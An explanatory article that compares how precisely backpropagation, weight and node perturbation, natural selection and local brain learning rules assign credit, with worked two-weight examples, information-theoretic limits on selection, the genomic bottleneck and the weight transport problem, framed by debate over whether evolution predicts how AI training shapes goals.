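# Exact Gradients, Natural Selection and Local Brain Learning: How Precisely Each Can Shape a System's Goals

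## How backpropagation, selection and local rules assign credit

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Engineers start with random settings, run the network on examples, measure how badly it does, change every setting slightly to improve its performance, and repeat this many times. Nearly all present-day systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, use an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate the changes. Natural selection shaped animals' abilities by altering gene pools over many generations through differences in survival and reproduction. Within a lifetime, an animal's brain also alters its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in response to experience. In each case, information about success or failure changes the system's inner workings, but the amount of information varies enormously.

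A parameter, or weight, is one of a network's adjustable numbers; a large language model has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network did on some data, and training lowers it. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which internal parts were responsible for a result and how each should change. A teaching signal is the information that reaches a parameter, a synapse or a gene pool and determines how it changes. It can be scalar, meaning that every part receives the same number, or vectorized, meaning that it differs from neuron to neuron.

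People draw opposite lessons about AI from these differences. Some writers treat evolution as a precedent: selection favoured the spread of genes, yet humans want many other things, so training an AI on a chosen loss may likewise fail to instil the goals its designers intended. Others think the precedent is weak, because gradients adjust a network far more precisely than selection ever adjusted a genome. The mathematics partly supports both views. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* argues that training resembles evolution more than it resembles human learning, and that under a handful of assumptions the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. It also describes backpropagation as a vastly more efficient way of computing that update. So the two processes could move in the same direction on average and still differ hugely in how reliably any single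 step follows it. We can begin to calculate the size of that difference with just two weights.

### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input x by a first weight w1 to get a hidden value h, then multiplies h by a second weight w2 to get its output y:

h = w1 · x  and  y = w2 · h = w2 · w1 · x

Let x = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.5. Then h = 2 and y = 1. Suppose the correct output is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, L = ½(y − 3)², then L = ½ × (−2)² = 2. The output is too low, and raising either weight would raise it. How much should each weight change?

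The difficulty is that the training data supply a target for y but not for h. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made backpropagation famous, calls such units "hidden" because the task does not specify what they should do. One of its test problems was to judge whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical about its midpoint. No single input provides evidence either way, so a network that only adds up evidence from its inputs cannot solve the problem. A solution needs intermediate units, and the learning procedure must determine what they respond to. With backpropagation, the network reached a solution using just two hidden units, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns.

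### The backward pass

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the loss and working backward. By that rule, if a affects b and b affects c, the rate at which c changes with a is the rate at which b changes with a multiplied by the rate at which c changes with b.

- The loss changes with the output at the rate ∂L/∂y = y − 3 = −2.
- The output is w2 times h, so it changes with w2 at the rate h = 2. Hence ∂L/∂w2 = −2 × 2 = −4.
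- The output changes with h at the rate w2 = 0.5, so ∂L/∂h = −2 × 0.5 = −1.
- The hidden value changes with w1 at the rate x = 1. Hence ∂L/∂w1 = −1 × 1 = −1.

The gradient, listing w1 before w2, is (−1, −4). Both entries are negative, so a small increase in either weight lowers the loss. The entry for w2 is four times as large because w2 multiplies a value of 2, whereas a change in w1 is halved when it is multiplied by w2. Gradient descent then multiplies each entry by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 goes to 2.1 and w2 to 0.9, the output rises to 1.89, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.62.

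A full network works the same way with more bookkeeping. In the forward pass, each unit j adds up the outputs of the units below it, each multiplied by the weight on its connection, to get a total input s_j, and a smooth curve turns s_j into the unit's own output y_j. The backward pass of Rumelhart and colleagues begins at the top with ∂L/∂y_j = y_j − d_j, where d_j is the desired output. Multiplying by the slope of the curve gives ∂L/∂s_j. From there, two formulas do the rest:

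∂L/∂w_ji = ∂L/∂s_j · y_i  and  ∂L/∂y_i = Σ_j ∂L/∂s_j · w_ji

The formula on the left gives the gradient for the weight that connects unit i to unit j. The one on the right adds up unit i's effects on the loss through all the units it feeds. The calculation for the next layer down starts from that sum, and the process repeats down to the bottom layer. This saves computation because the derivatives for one layer are reused for every layer beneath it, just as −2 was used for both weights in the two-weight network.

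A computer can apply the chain rule forward from the inputs or backward from the result. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Flügel, Coquelin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the forward direction needs one pass for each input and the backward direction one pass for each output. Training has an enormous number of inputs, the parameters, and only one output, the loss, so a single backward pass gives the whole gradient. By a standard bound, running the function plus one backward pass takes at most four times as much computation as running the function alone. In practice, the backward pass takes about twice as long as running the function, whether there are a thousand parameters or a billion.

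Backpropagation would be hard for a brain to implement. Computing the entry for w1 required the current value of w2. A synapse doing the same would need information about the strengths of other synapses further along the pathway, carried by signals running backwards. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, by Werfel, Xie and Seung, lists the difficult requirements: two-way synapses, units that can distinguish different kinds of signals and process them differently, and, for sequences in time, the ability to run backwards. Neuroscientists have proposed ways around some of these obstacles, including feedback alignment.

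### Nudging the weights and watching the loss

Suppose now that nobody can compute derivatives. All one can do is run the network and read off the loss. Weight perturbation makes do with that. It adds a small random nudge to every weight at once, checks whether the loss went up or down, and forms an estimate of the gradient from the result:

estimate = (new loss − old loss) / σ² × nudges

Here σ is the typical size of a nudge. Training moves the weights in the direction of the nudges if the loss fell, and in the opposite direction if it rose.

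Nudging w1 up by 0.1 and w2 down by 0.1 changes the output to 2.1 × 0.4 = 0.84 and raises the loss from 2 to 2.3328. Dividing the increase of 0.3328 by 0.01 gives 33.28, and multiplying that by each nudge gives a gradient estimate of about (+3.3, −3.3). The true gradient is (−1, −4). The estimate has the right sign for w2 but the wrong sign for w1, so training on this trial would lower w1 when it should raise it. The error arises because raising w1 reduced the loss but lowering w2 increased it by more, and the estimate uses only the total change.

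With two weights and nudges of a fixed size there are just four possible trials, so one can write them all down:

| Nudge to w1 | Nudge to w2 | New loss | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.5138 | (−4.86, −4.86) |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 2.3328 | (+3.33, −3.33) |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 1.7298 | (+2.70, −2.70) |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 2.5088 | (−5.09, −5.09) |
| Average | | | (−0.98, −4.00) |

Half the trials give the wrong sign for w1, and none is close to the true gradient. The average over all trials almost equals it, and the small remaining gap comes from the size of the nudges. The estimate is therefore very nearly unbiased but has high variance. A modest step against the misleading estimate (+3.3, −3.3) still lowers the loss, because raising w2 reduces the loss more than lowering w1 increases it. Flügel and colleagues prove a general version of this for forward gradients, a related method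 that computes the exact slope of the loss along a random direction. Unless that slope is zero, the estimate always lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient. But an exact slope along the same nudge would still mix the effects of the two weights, giving (+3, −3), with the same wrong sign for w1.

Nudging one weight at a time gives much better estimates. Raising w1 alone by 0.1 gives an estimate of −0.99 for its entry in the gradient, and raising w2 alone gives −3.8. However, this method requires one extra run of the network per weight, which is impractical for a network with a billion weights.

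A variant called node perturbation adds the noise to the neurons instead of the weights. Raising the output y from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss to 1.805. The same formula gives a slope of about −1.95 for y, and multiplying by the activity on the incoming connection, h = 2, gives −3.9 for w2. How a weight affects the neuron it feeds is already known, so the method only has to find the neuron's effect on the loss by trial. This saves nothing in this network, which has as many neurons as weights, but a neuron with a thousand incoming connections would need only one noise source instead of a thousand.

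### Selection and a local rule on the same problem

If the two weights are treated as genes, the nudged network (2.1, 0.4) is a mutant of (2, 0.5). The mutant does worse, so it leaves fewer descendants. Selection depends only on this overall performance. The mutation in w1 alone would have lowered the loss to 1.90, while the mutation in w2 alone would have raised it to 2.42. Because both are in the same organism, the good mutation tends to disappear along with the bad one. Weight perturbation would respond to this failure by moving the weights in the opposite direction, whereas selection leaves the parents where they are. In a large population with all four kinds of mutant, the average shifts towards the fitter ones, and in this sense selection can follow a gradient.

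The toy model also makes selection look more effective than it is, by letting it act directly on the weights that produce behavior. In animals, selection acts on heritable information from which a brain grows, and the brain then learns. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) simulated this separation in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They trained each network in a population by gradient descent, scored the trained version, and then passed on, with mutations, the weights that the best networks had *before* training. After 4,000 generations on a task of matching items to their attributes, the inherited networks were no better at the task before training, but they learned it in 148 rounds of training, against 1,597 for a network without such ancestors.

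Local learning rules are a different kind of thing again. A local rule changes a synapse using only information physically available at that synapse. The classic example, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection according to the product of the activity on its two sides. Multiply that by a reward which every synapse receives alike, and the result is a simple rule for learning from success:

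change in weight = learning rate × reward × activity before × activity after

On the two-weight network, w1 connects x = 1 to h = 2 and the second weight connects h = 2 to y = 1, so the activity product is 2 for both. The rule therefore changes both weights by the same amount, whatever the reward, while gradient descent would change them in a ratio of one to four. The rule also has no information about whether the output was too high or too low. If the reward is the negative of the loss, −2, both weights shrink and the output moves further from the target of 3. A positive reward would make both weights grow, which is right in this case but would be wrong if the target were 0.5.

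Weight perturbation is also local, since each synapse needs only its own perturbation and one shared number, as Inoue (2026) points out in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*. Yet it follows the gradient on average, while the reward-times-activity rule need not, so locality alone does not explain the difference. Weight perturbation multiplies the reward by a random change to each synapse. These changes are independent of one another, so over many trials the correlation between a synapse's changes and the loss isolates that synapse's effect. The reward-times-activity rule uses ordinary activity, which is not independently randomized in this way. A rule that multiplied reward by random *deviations* in a neuron's activity would be much closer to node perturbation, with similar advantages and noise.

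### How the noise grows with the number of parameters

With two weights, a wrong sign occurs in half the trials and four trials are enough to correct it, but when there are a million weights, the effect of any one is hard to detect among the effects of the other 999,999.

Werfel and colleagues worked out how this affects learning speed in the simplest case, a network with a single layer of weights and no nonlinearity, where they could calculate the learning curve exactly. One of their simulations had 20 inputs and 25 outputs, so 500 weights. For a network of that size, their formulas imply that exact gradient descent removes about 1/20 of the remaining error with each example, node perturbation about 1/500, and weight perturbation about 1/10,000, each at its best learning rate. In general, node perturbation is slower than exact gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs,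 and weight perturbation is slower than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs.

In weight perturbation, each update is the true gradient plus noise, and the noise is typically larger than the gradient by a factor of the square root of the number of weights. Averaging reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of samples, so it takes about as many samples as there are weights to distinguish the gradient from the noise. Earlier work had argued that the maximum learning rate should fall only with the square root of the dimension, which would have let perturbation methods learn much faster in high dimensions. Werfel and colleagues found that it falls in inverse proportion to the dimension, and their simulations agreed.

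The same pattern appears in echo state networks, a quite different architecture. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) reports that the extra variance grows with the square of the number of units under weight perturbation, but only in proportion to the number of units under node perturbation. The number of weights is roughly the square of the number of units, so in both cases the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of elements that receive noise. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, 2022) also reports lower variance from perturbing activities than from perturbing weights.

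Zeroth-order optimisation, the branch of mathematics that minimises functions using only their values, gives a formula for the quality of an estimate. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, consider a linear function of d parameters and average the results of N random trials. The expected squared error of the estimate is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. The estimate is right on average, so its expected squared length equals the gradient's own squared length plus that error, a factor of 1 + (d + 1)/N. Only the part of it that points along the gradient is useful, and that part has, on average, the length of the gradient itself. Dividing the useful length by the typical total length gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the truth, which for large d is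 approximately

alignment ≈ √(N / (N + d))

An alignment of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. For a billion parameters and a thousand trials, the formula gives an alignment of 0.001. With as many trials as parameters, it gives 0.71. Reaching 0.95 takes a little over nine trials per parameter.

The formula slightly overestimates alignment when there are few trials. For a single trial in many dimensions, Flügel and colleagues give the average alignment as √(2/(πd)), about a fifth below the formula's value. They also found that in 64 dimensions, an estimate from 64 random directions still fell short of the true gradient, even though 64 independent measurements are enough to reconstruct it perfectly. Simple averaging wastes some of the information because the random directions overlap. Berahas and colleagues ran a similar test in 32 dimensions and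 found that even with 128 trials, the error was smaller than half the gradient's length only about half the time. They concluded that, in the standard setting they studied, one needs at least as many random directions as there are dimensions, and could then just as well nudge the parameters one by one.

Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, measured this on networks that classify pictures of clothing. The number of trials needed to reach an alignment of 0.95 rose in proportion to the number of weights for weight perturbation, and with the square root of that number for node perturbation. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied evolution strategies, a training method that scores many noisy copies of a network and moves the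 original towards the better ones. With 3,274,634 weights and 10,000 noisy copies per update, the estimated gradient had a correlation of 3.9% with the exact one, while the formula predicts about 5.5%. Part of the shortfall is probably noise added by using each copy's raw score without first subtracting the unperturbed network's score.

### Why a badly aimed step can still train a network

Despite a correlation of only 3.9%, the network of Zhang and colleagues correctly recognised 96.99% of handwritten digits after 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69% for the same network after as many updates with exact gradients.

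Oripov and colleagues went further and did no averaging. They updated the weights after every nudge, so each step went only roughly downhill. The number of steps needed to reach 80% accuracy varied by less than a factor of ten across networks that differed in size by a factor of more than a thousand. On a network of about 255,000 weights, the final accuracy matched backpropagation's 91.6%. Node perturbation's theoretical advantage also shrank in practice. On a network of a million weights, it reached 80% only twice as fast as weight perturbation. Convolutional layers, which reuse a few weights across a whole image, can even have more activities than weights. One had 480 weights and 37,632 activities.

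Werfel and colleagues had already supplied most of the explanation for this apparent contradiction of the scaling results. When they gave all three methods the same, sufficiently small learning rate, the learning curves were identical. For small steps, only the component along the gradient changes the loss appreciably, and the perpendicular components mostly cancel over time. The averaging still happens, but over many steps instead of within each one. The advantage of an exact gradient is that it allows much larger steps.

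Their analysis also assumes the worst case, in which every direction in weight space matters equally. In many problems, far fewer directions matter. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that receives two copies of every input. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder. The journal version of the Werfel analysis, *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* (2005), similarly cautions that its conclusions depend on the inputs and the target and "are not universally applicable".

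So imprecision can slow learning more than it lowers final performance, but the slowdown can be very large. Inoue trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits by weight perturbation and reached about 97% accuracy, while backpropagation had peaked early at 97.5–98%. Weight perturbation took up to 450,000 updates of 4,000 images each, or 30,000 passes through the data. After ten passes, weight perturbation had reached 90.2% and backpropagation 97.4%, and with five hidden layers weight perturbation reached only 73.1%.

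Noisy methods also may not always catch up with exact gradients. Flügel and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, an image model with an architecture similar to that of language models, on the same digits. The error was 2.36% with the exact gradient, 60.53% with one random direction per step, and 36.06% with sixteen. Results on easy image tasks with forgiving architectures are some evidence that training can work with low precision, but little evidence about how low the precision can go before training fails.

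### What "exact" covers

Backpropagation computes the exact gradient, up to rounding, of a particular loss on a particular batch of data at the current weights. Readers can easily take "exact" to mean more than that.

Training usually computes each gradient on a small random sample of the data. Zhang and colleagues drew pairs of such samples, with 50 digits in each, and compared the two exact gradients at the same weights. The correlation between the gradients averaged 39%, ten times what 10,000 noisy copies achieved. Each gradient was exact for its own 50 images but only a rough guide to the rest of the data.

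Even when the gradient is exact, too large a step can increase the loss, because a derivative describes only what happens for vanishingly small changes. On the two-weight network, an update using the exact gradient (−1, −4) and a learning rate of 0.5 moves both weights to 2.5. The output rises to 6.25, and the loss rises from 2 to about 5.3. A series of small, correct steps can also lead into a local minimum, a point where every small change increases the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues called this the most obvious drawback of their procedure, but reported that in practice their networks rarely got stuck in a bad local minimum.

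Computing a gradient exactly also doesn't correct a mistake in the loss. Suppose someone mistyped the target as 3 when the intended answer was 0.5. Backpropagation still computes (−1, −4) exactly, and training raises an output that was already too high. The gradient for the intended target would have been (+0.25, +1), with both signs reversed. Given enough trials, a crude perturbation method with the right target would end up closer to the intended output than an exact gradient with the wrong one. Comparisons between backpropagation and selection mostly concern how faithfully the parameters follow a teaching signal, but addressing most fears about AI training would also require knowing whether that signal describes the intended goal.

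Even when the target is correct, the loss measures error only on the training data. Training the two-weight network to zero loss means finding weights whose product is 3, so that it triples its input. But the designers may have wanted a network that adds two. Both rules turn 1 into 3, but given 2, tripling produces 6 and adding two produces 4. A larger network could represent either rule, and the gradient on the single training example would be exactly zero for both, so training would not favor one or correct the other.

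Networks often generalize from their training as people hoped. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of the 104 relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian with the same structure, and it got the remaining four right. Its hidden units had come to represent features that were not in the inputs, such as a person's generation and branch of the family. The gradient contained no term for the four held-out relationships, so the network's success on them came from the regularity of the family trees and from a narrow hidden layer that favored shared structure.

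Two training methods can also produce networks that score equally well but behave differently. Midler and Pan Vazquez trained the same small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, once with a genetic algorithm, which mutates the weights of the best performers, and once with gradient descent. Both versions kept the pole up for the full 1,000 time steps in all 50 test episodes. They then fed each version 10,000 states drawn uniformly at random, presumably including many that a well-balanced pole never enters. The two networks usually agreed on whether to push left or right, but the distributions of their responses differed significantly.

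## Natural selection: how much a population can learn per generation

Suppose that each pair of parents has 16 offspring and only two of them, or one in eight, live to breed. Selection has then supplied up to 3 bits of information, because each bit rules out half of the possibilities and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. It supplies less if some of the deaths are due to chance, and nothing if all of them are, because the survivors' genes are then a random sample of what was there before.

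This view treats a population as a learner whose teaching signal is which individuals reproduce. Ogbunugafor, Mian and colleagues (2022) take the idea literally and interpret a standard model of selection and genetic drift (chance changes in how common each gene is) as an algorithm for finding the better genotype. Biologists and others have argued for decades over versions of the question of whether the gene pool receives 3 bits in total or 3 bits from each family. In a large population, the answers can differ by a factor of thousands.

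### Counting deaths, then bits

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane started from deaths. For a rare, helpful version of a gene to replace the common version, the individuals that lack it have to die, or fail to breed, at a higher rate. In 1957 Haldane calculated how many such deaths a complete replacement takes. Nunney (2003), in *The cost of natural selection revisited*, gives the formula, where p₀ is the helpful version's initial share of the gene pool:

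deaths ÷ population size = −2 ln(p₀)

If the new gene variant starts at a frequency of one in a million, the replacement takes about 28 times as many deaths as the population has members. This total doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because a smaller advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but needs more generations. Haldane took 30 as typical and assumed that genetic differences account for about a tenth of all deaths, which gives one replacement every 300 generations.

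Motoo Kimura converted the deaths into bits of information in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) and *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He found that a population gains 1.44 bits per unit of "load", the fitness it gives up while replacements are under way. By this measure, a genome contains more information the less likely it is to arise by chance. Kimura put the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. He estimated the load using Haldane's rate of one replacement per 300 generations, so his result is not an independent check on Haldane.

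Nunney tested Haldane's rate by simulating populations in a steadily changing environment, with up to seven genes under selection, and finding the fastest change they could survive. That limit depended mainly on how many helpful mutations arose per generation, which Haldane's formula leaves out. When more than one arose every two generations, populations could replace genes substantially faster than Haldane had estimated, but with fewer mutations the maximum rate fell steeply. At a realistic mutation rate, populations larger than about 50,000 could adapt faster than Haldane's rate.

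### Does sex raise the limit?

Robert Worden derived a stricter-looking limit in 1995 and defended it in a postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He counts information in the visible traits of a species. If half its members have blue eyes and half brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also counts as one bit. The long-run gain for the whole species is at most log₂(offspring per pair ÷ 2) bits per generation, which is 3 bits for the litter of 16. A lineage of moles that still carried switched-off genes for eyes could exceed the limit for a while, but only by recovering old information.

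All organs and behaviors share this allowance, so Worden expects the brain to get less than one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, two million years of human evolution would have added less than 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) to the brain's design.

David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999 and repeated it in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In MacKay's model, each site in the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. If 10,000 sites are set at random, individuals average 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. The population doubles, the less fit half dies, and the survivors average about 40 more good sites than before. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next round of deaths can produce a similar gain.

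With sex, the gain per generation in the model grows with the square root of the number of sites, so a genome of 10⁸ bits gains on the order of 10,000 bits. Without sex, the population gains only about one bit per generation, because good sites in different individuals can't be combined in one descendant and further progress depends on new mutations.

Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. Whether a protein folds properly depends on how its parts fit together, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if a single enzyme fails. Fitness is then more like a product than a sum, because a single factor of zero makes the total zero.

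That seems right for the origin of a new organ, but it is much less convincing for the small differences that already exist within a population, where MacKay assumed only that effects add up approximately. Genome studies commonly find traits that depend on many sites, each with a small effect. It isn't much of a problem by itself if the effects multiply instead, because multiplying fitness by 1.01 for each good site is the same as adding a constant to the logarithm of fitness.

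### The 25-megabyte genome

A population also has to keep what it has learned, since copying errors degrade the genome in every generation. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information a mammal's genome could keep. He started from the litter of 16 and took 1 bit per generation as realistic for mammals. In his argument, each harmful mutation leads to one death, however mild it is, because a milder mutation spreads to more carriers before it kills. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation, so 1 bit of selection can protect about 10⁸ bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

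Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the bound, but the bound did not appear in the results. According to Yudkowsky's later *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, this is because one death can remove many mutations. If individuals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the half with the most mutations dies, the average falls by about 80 in one generation.

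On this reasoning, the sustainable genome grows with the inverse *square* of the mutation rate. For mammals it would be around 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times the length of the human genome. The calculation assumes random mating and deaths that fall exactly on the least fit. No wild population meets these conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how much human DNA is meaningful, but it does remove the argument for the 25-megabyte figure.

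### Information as a departure from chance

Much of this dispute came from people counting different things. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give a definition that covers most of the cases. Imagine running the same stretch of evolution many times with selection, and many times without it. Information is the difference between the two spreads of outcomes, which they measure by the KL divergence:

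D = Σ ψ(u) · log₂[ψ(u) / φ(u)]

The sum runs over every possible outcome u. Here ψ(u) is the probability of u with selection, and φ(u) is its probability under neutral evolution, where only mutation, drift and other chance processes operate. D is zero if selection changes no probabilities. If selection guarantees one base at a site where all four would otherwise be equally likely, then D = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

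The outcome can be the state of the whole gene pool, the genotype of a randomly chosen individual, or that individual's traits. The amount of information can only stay the same or shrink from each of these to the next, so any limit for the gene pool also applies to bodies and behavior.

On this measure, increasing MacKay's good sites from 50% to 50.4% of 10,000 sites adds less than half a bit, even though 40 more sites are good. About 65 generations later, if the population is large and the sites stay independent, three quarters of the sites are good and one more generation adds roughly 55 bits. So Worden had a point about the definition, but MacKay was still right that sex can let a population gain more than one bit per generation.

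Hledík and colleagues then prove a general limit:

gain in D per generation ≤ k · N · C

N is the population size. k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection, averaged over the states the population might be in:

C = Σ x · w · log₂ w

Here x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If everyone is equally fit, C is zero. When selection is weak, C is roughly the variance in relative fitness divided by 1.39.

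For the litter of 16, this formula gives C = ⅛ × 8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits, since one eighth of the offspring have a relative fitness of 8 and the rest have 0. These are the same 3 bits as before, but the limit multiplies them by N, or by 2N with sexual reproduction, because each choice of a parent is a separate opportunity for selection to influence the gene pool.

### Why weak selection is cheap

Earlier researchers found no factor of N because they studied strong selection or treated evolution as deterministic. Take a population of 100 in which one individual carries a helpful variant. By luck alone, the variant would eventually take over with probability 1/100. To make that certain, selection must let only the carrier breed, which gains log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. If selection instead doubles the probability from 1% to 2%, the gain is only 0.0056 bits,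 but the cost can be as low as 0.00006 under the limit. For very weak selection, the gain approaches 100 bits per unit of cost, which matches the population size.

Strong selection is wasteful because much of its effect is to make a variant spread faster than it would by chance, when only whether the variant takes over matters in the end.

Weak selection also maintains information more efficiently. A strongly selected site with two variants can hold at most 1 bit, and selection has to remove every harmful mutation as soon as it appears. Strong selection therefore maintains about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate, while weak selection on unlinked sites maintains about N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)].

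Hledík and colleagues checked this in a simulated population of 40 with 1,000 sites, free recombination, and a 1% fitness advantage for each good site. The average site held only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to carrying the better variant about two thirds of the time. Together the sites held 88 bits, and the typical number of good sites was about ten standard deviations above what chance would produce. The amount of selection needed to maintain this was 0.0012 per generation, about one fiftieth as much per bit as the formula for strong selection gives. This gain in efficiency is smaller without recombination. It is also smaller when selection is strong overall, because chance associations between sites interfere.

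For a human-sized example they take N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03:

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases and can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. At 600 bits per generation, filling a tenth of it takes a million generations. At Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits it would take two billion. (The paper gives the fitness variance in this example as 0.018, but its own weak-selection formula implies about 0.04.)

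Hledík and colleagues doubt that our ancestors gained information this fast, since some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier adaptation. Even the maximum, 600 bits, is very little for a genome of three billion bases. By contrast, a single backward pass computes a separate number for every parameter in a network.

### In what sense selection follows a gradient

Bits measure how much selection can change a population but not in which direction. For the direction, biologists use an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979:

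Δz̄ = G β

In the equation Δz̄ = Gβ, Δz̄ is the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient, β, is how fast the logarithm of average fitness rises with each of those averages. G is a table of the heritable variation in each trait and the covariances between traits. It multiplies the selection gradient as the learning rate multiplies the gradient in gradient descent.

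If each weight in the earlier two-weight network is an inherited trait and the logarithm of fitness is the negative of the loss, then β is about (1, 4), because the loss gradient was (−1, −4). If both weights have a heritable variance of 0.01 and vary independently, their averages change by (0.01, 0.04), which is an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01.

Suppose the genes that raise w1 tend to lower w2, with a covariance of −0.008. The response becomes (−0.022, +0.032), and w1 falls although selection favors raising it. If everyone in the population has the same w2, the response is (0.01, 0), and the more valuable change, in w2, can't happen until a mutation introduces variation. Evolution strategies avoid this distortion because engineers add independent noise of the same size to every parameter.

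Lande's equation gives only the expected change. With 100 parents, chance in which individuals breed shifts each trait's average by about 0.1/√100 = 0.01 in a typical generation, as much as the expected rise in w1 when the traits vary independently. β is also an average over the whole population and the conditions its members happened to meet. Selection still captures information about the environment, and *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (Frank, 2009) shows that the natural way to measure it is Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity.

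### The genomic bottleneck

Everything so far concerns genomes, and a genome doesn't list the settings of a brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the genome's capacity with the brain's wiring in a 2019 essay, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the target of one synapse among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list, without the strengths of the connections, needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is around 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if every base were used for it.

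The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list all the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the list would take roughly 60,000 bits, and the genome can hold 200 million.

The genome of an animal with a large brain must therefore encode rules for growing circuits and leave much of the detail to development and learning. Zador called this constraint the genomic bottleneck. It limits how directly selection can set anything in a human brain, including motives.

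A small number of selected bits can still matter a lot. Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a program in which most of the bits come from chance and existing code, and a programmer chooses only a limited number. The finished program could contain far more useful bits than the programmer chose.

In 2024 Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues tested the bottleneck on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the connection weights of a much larger one. The small network could be orders of magnitude more compact than those weights, and the large network, without any training of its own, could still perform almost as well as a fully trained one. On harder problems the compression also helped with learning new tasks. So a short description can encode a lot of innate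 ability, at least for the problems they tried.

But as Midler and Pan Vazquez point out, experiments of this kind pass learned weights from one generation to the next, and animals don't inherit the synaptic changes their parents acquired through learning. Their simulation passed on only each network's weights from before training, and the resulting networks learned about ten times faster but started out no better.

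Evolution had changed how the networks would learn, and a test of their performance at birth would have missed it. On the pole-balancing task, the inherited networks kept the pole up for about 5 time steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than untrained networks. Yet when Midler and Pan Vazquez fed them random states, their choices to push left or right matched those of successful networks well above chance. On the task of matching items to attributes, ordinary training separates plants from animals first and only later birds from fish, but networks with a long ancestry showed no such sequence.

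Evolution took 40 million rounds of training (4,000 generations of 100 networks, each trained for 100 rounds before selection) to save a descendant about 1,450 rounds. The descendants also learned the same task that their ancestors had faced, so the result doesn't show that evolution prepared them for anything new. And selection acted on the same weights that learning later adjusted, so each network inherited one number per connection. Midler and Pan Vazquez acknowledge that real genomes encode coarse wiring, not individual synaptic strengths. A human genome is too small to specify the starting strength of every synapse.

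## Feedback alignment and other ways a brain might approximate backpropagation

If a genome is too small to set the strength of every synapse, learning has to set most of them. Backpropagation would do this well, but neuroscientists objected to it as a theory of the brain almost as soon as it became popular. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Francis Crick (1989) complained that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects" and thought it unlikely that the brain used backpropagation.

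The best-known difficulty is the weight transport problem, which already came up with the two-weight network. The change to w1 depends on w2, which isn't available at the first synapse. Crick noted that the information would have to travel rapidly backward along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Axons do carry material backward, but orders of magnitude too slowly, as Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues note in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016). A brain could instead send errors back through separate fibres, and it has many connections that run backward. But each backward synapse would then have to match the strength of its forward counterpart, even as both changed.

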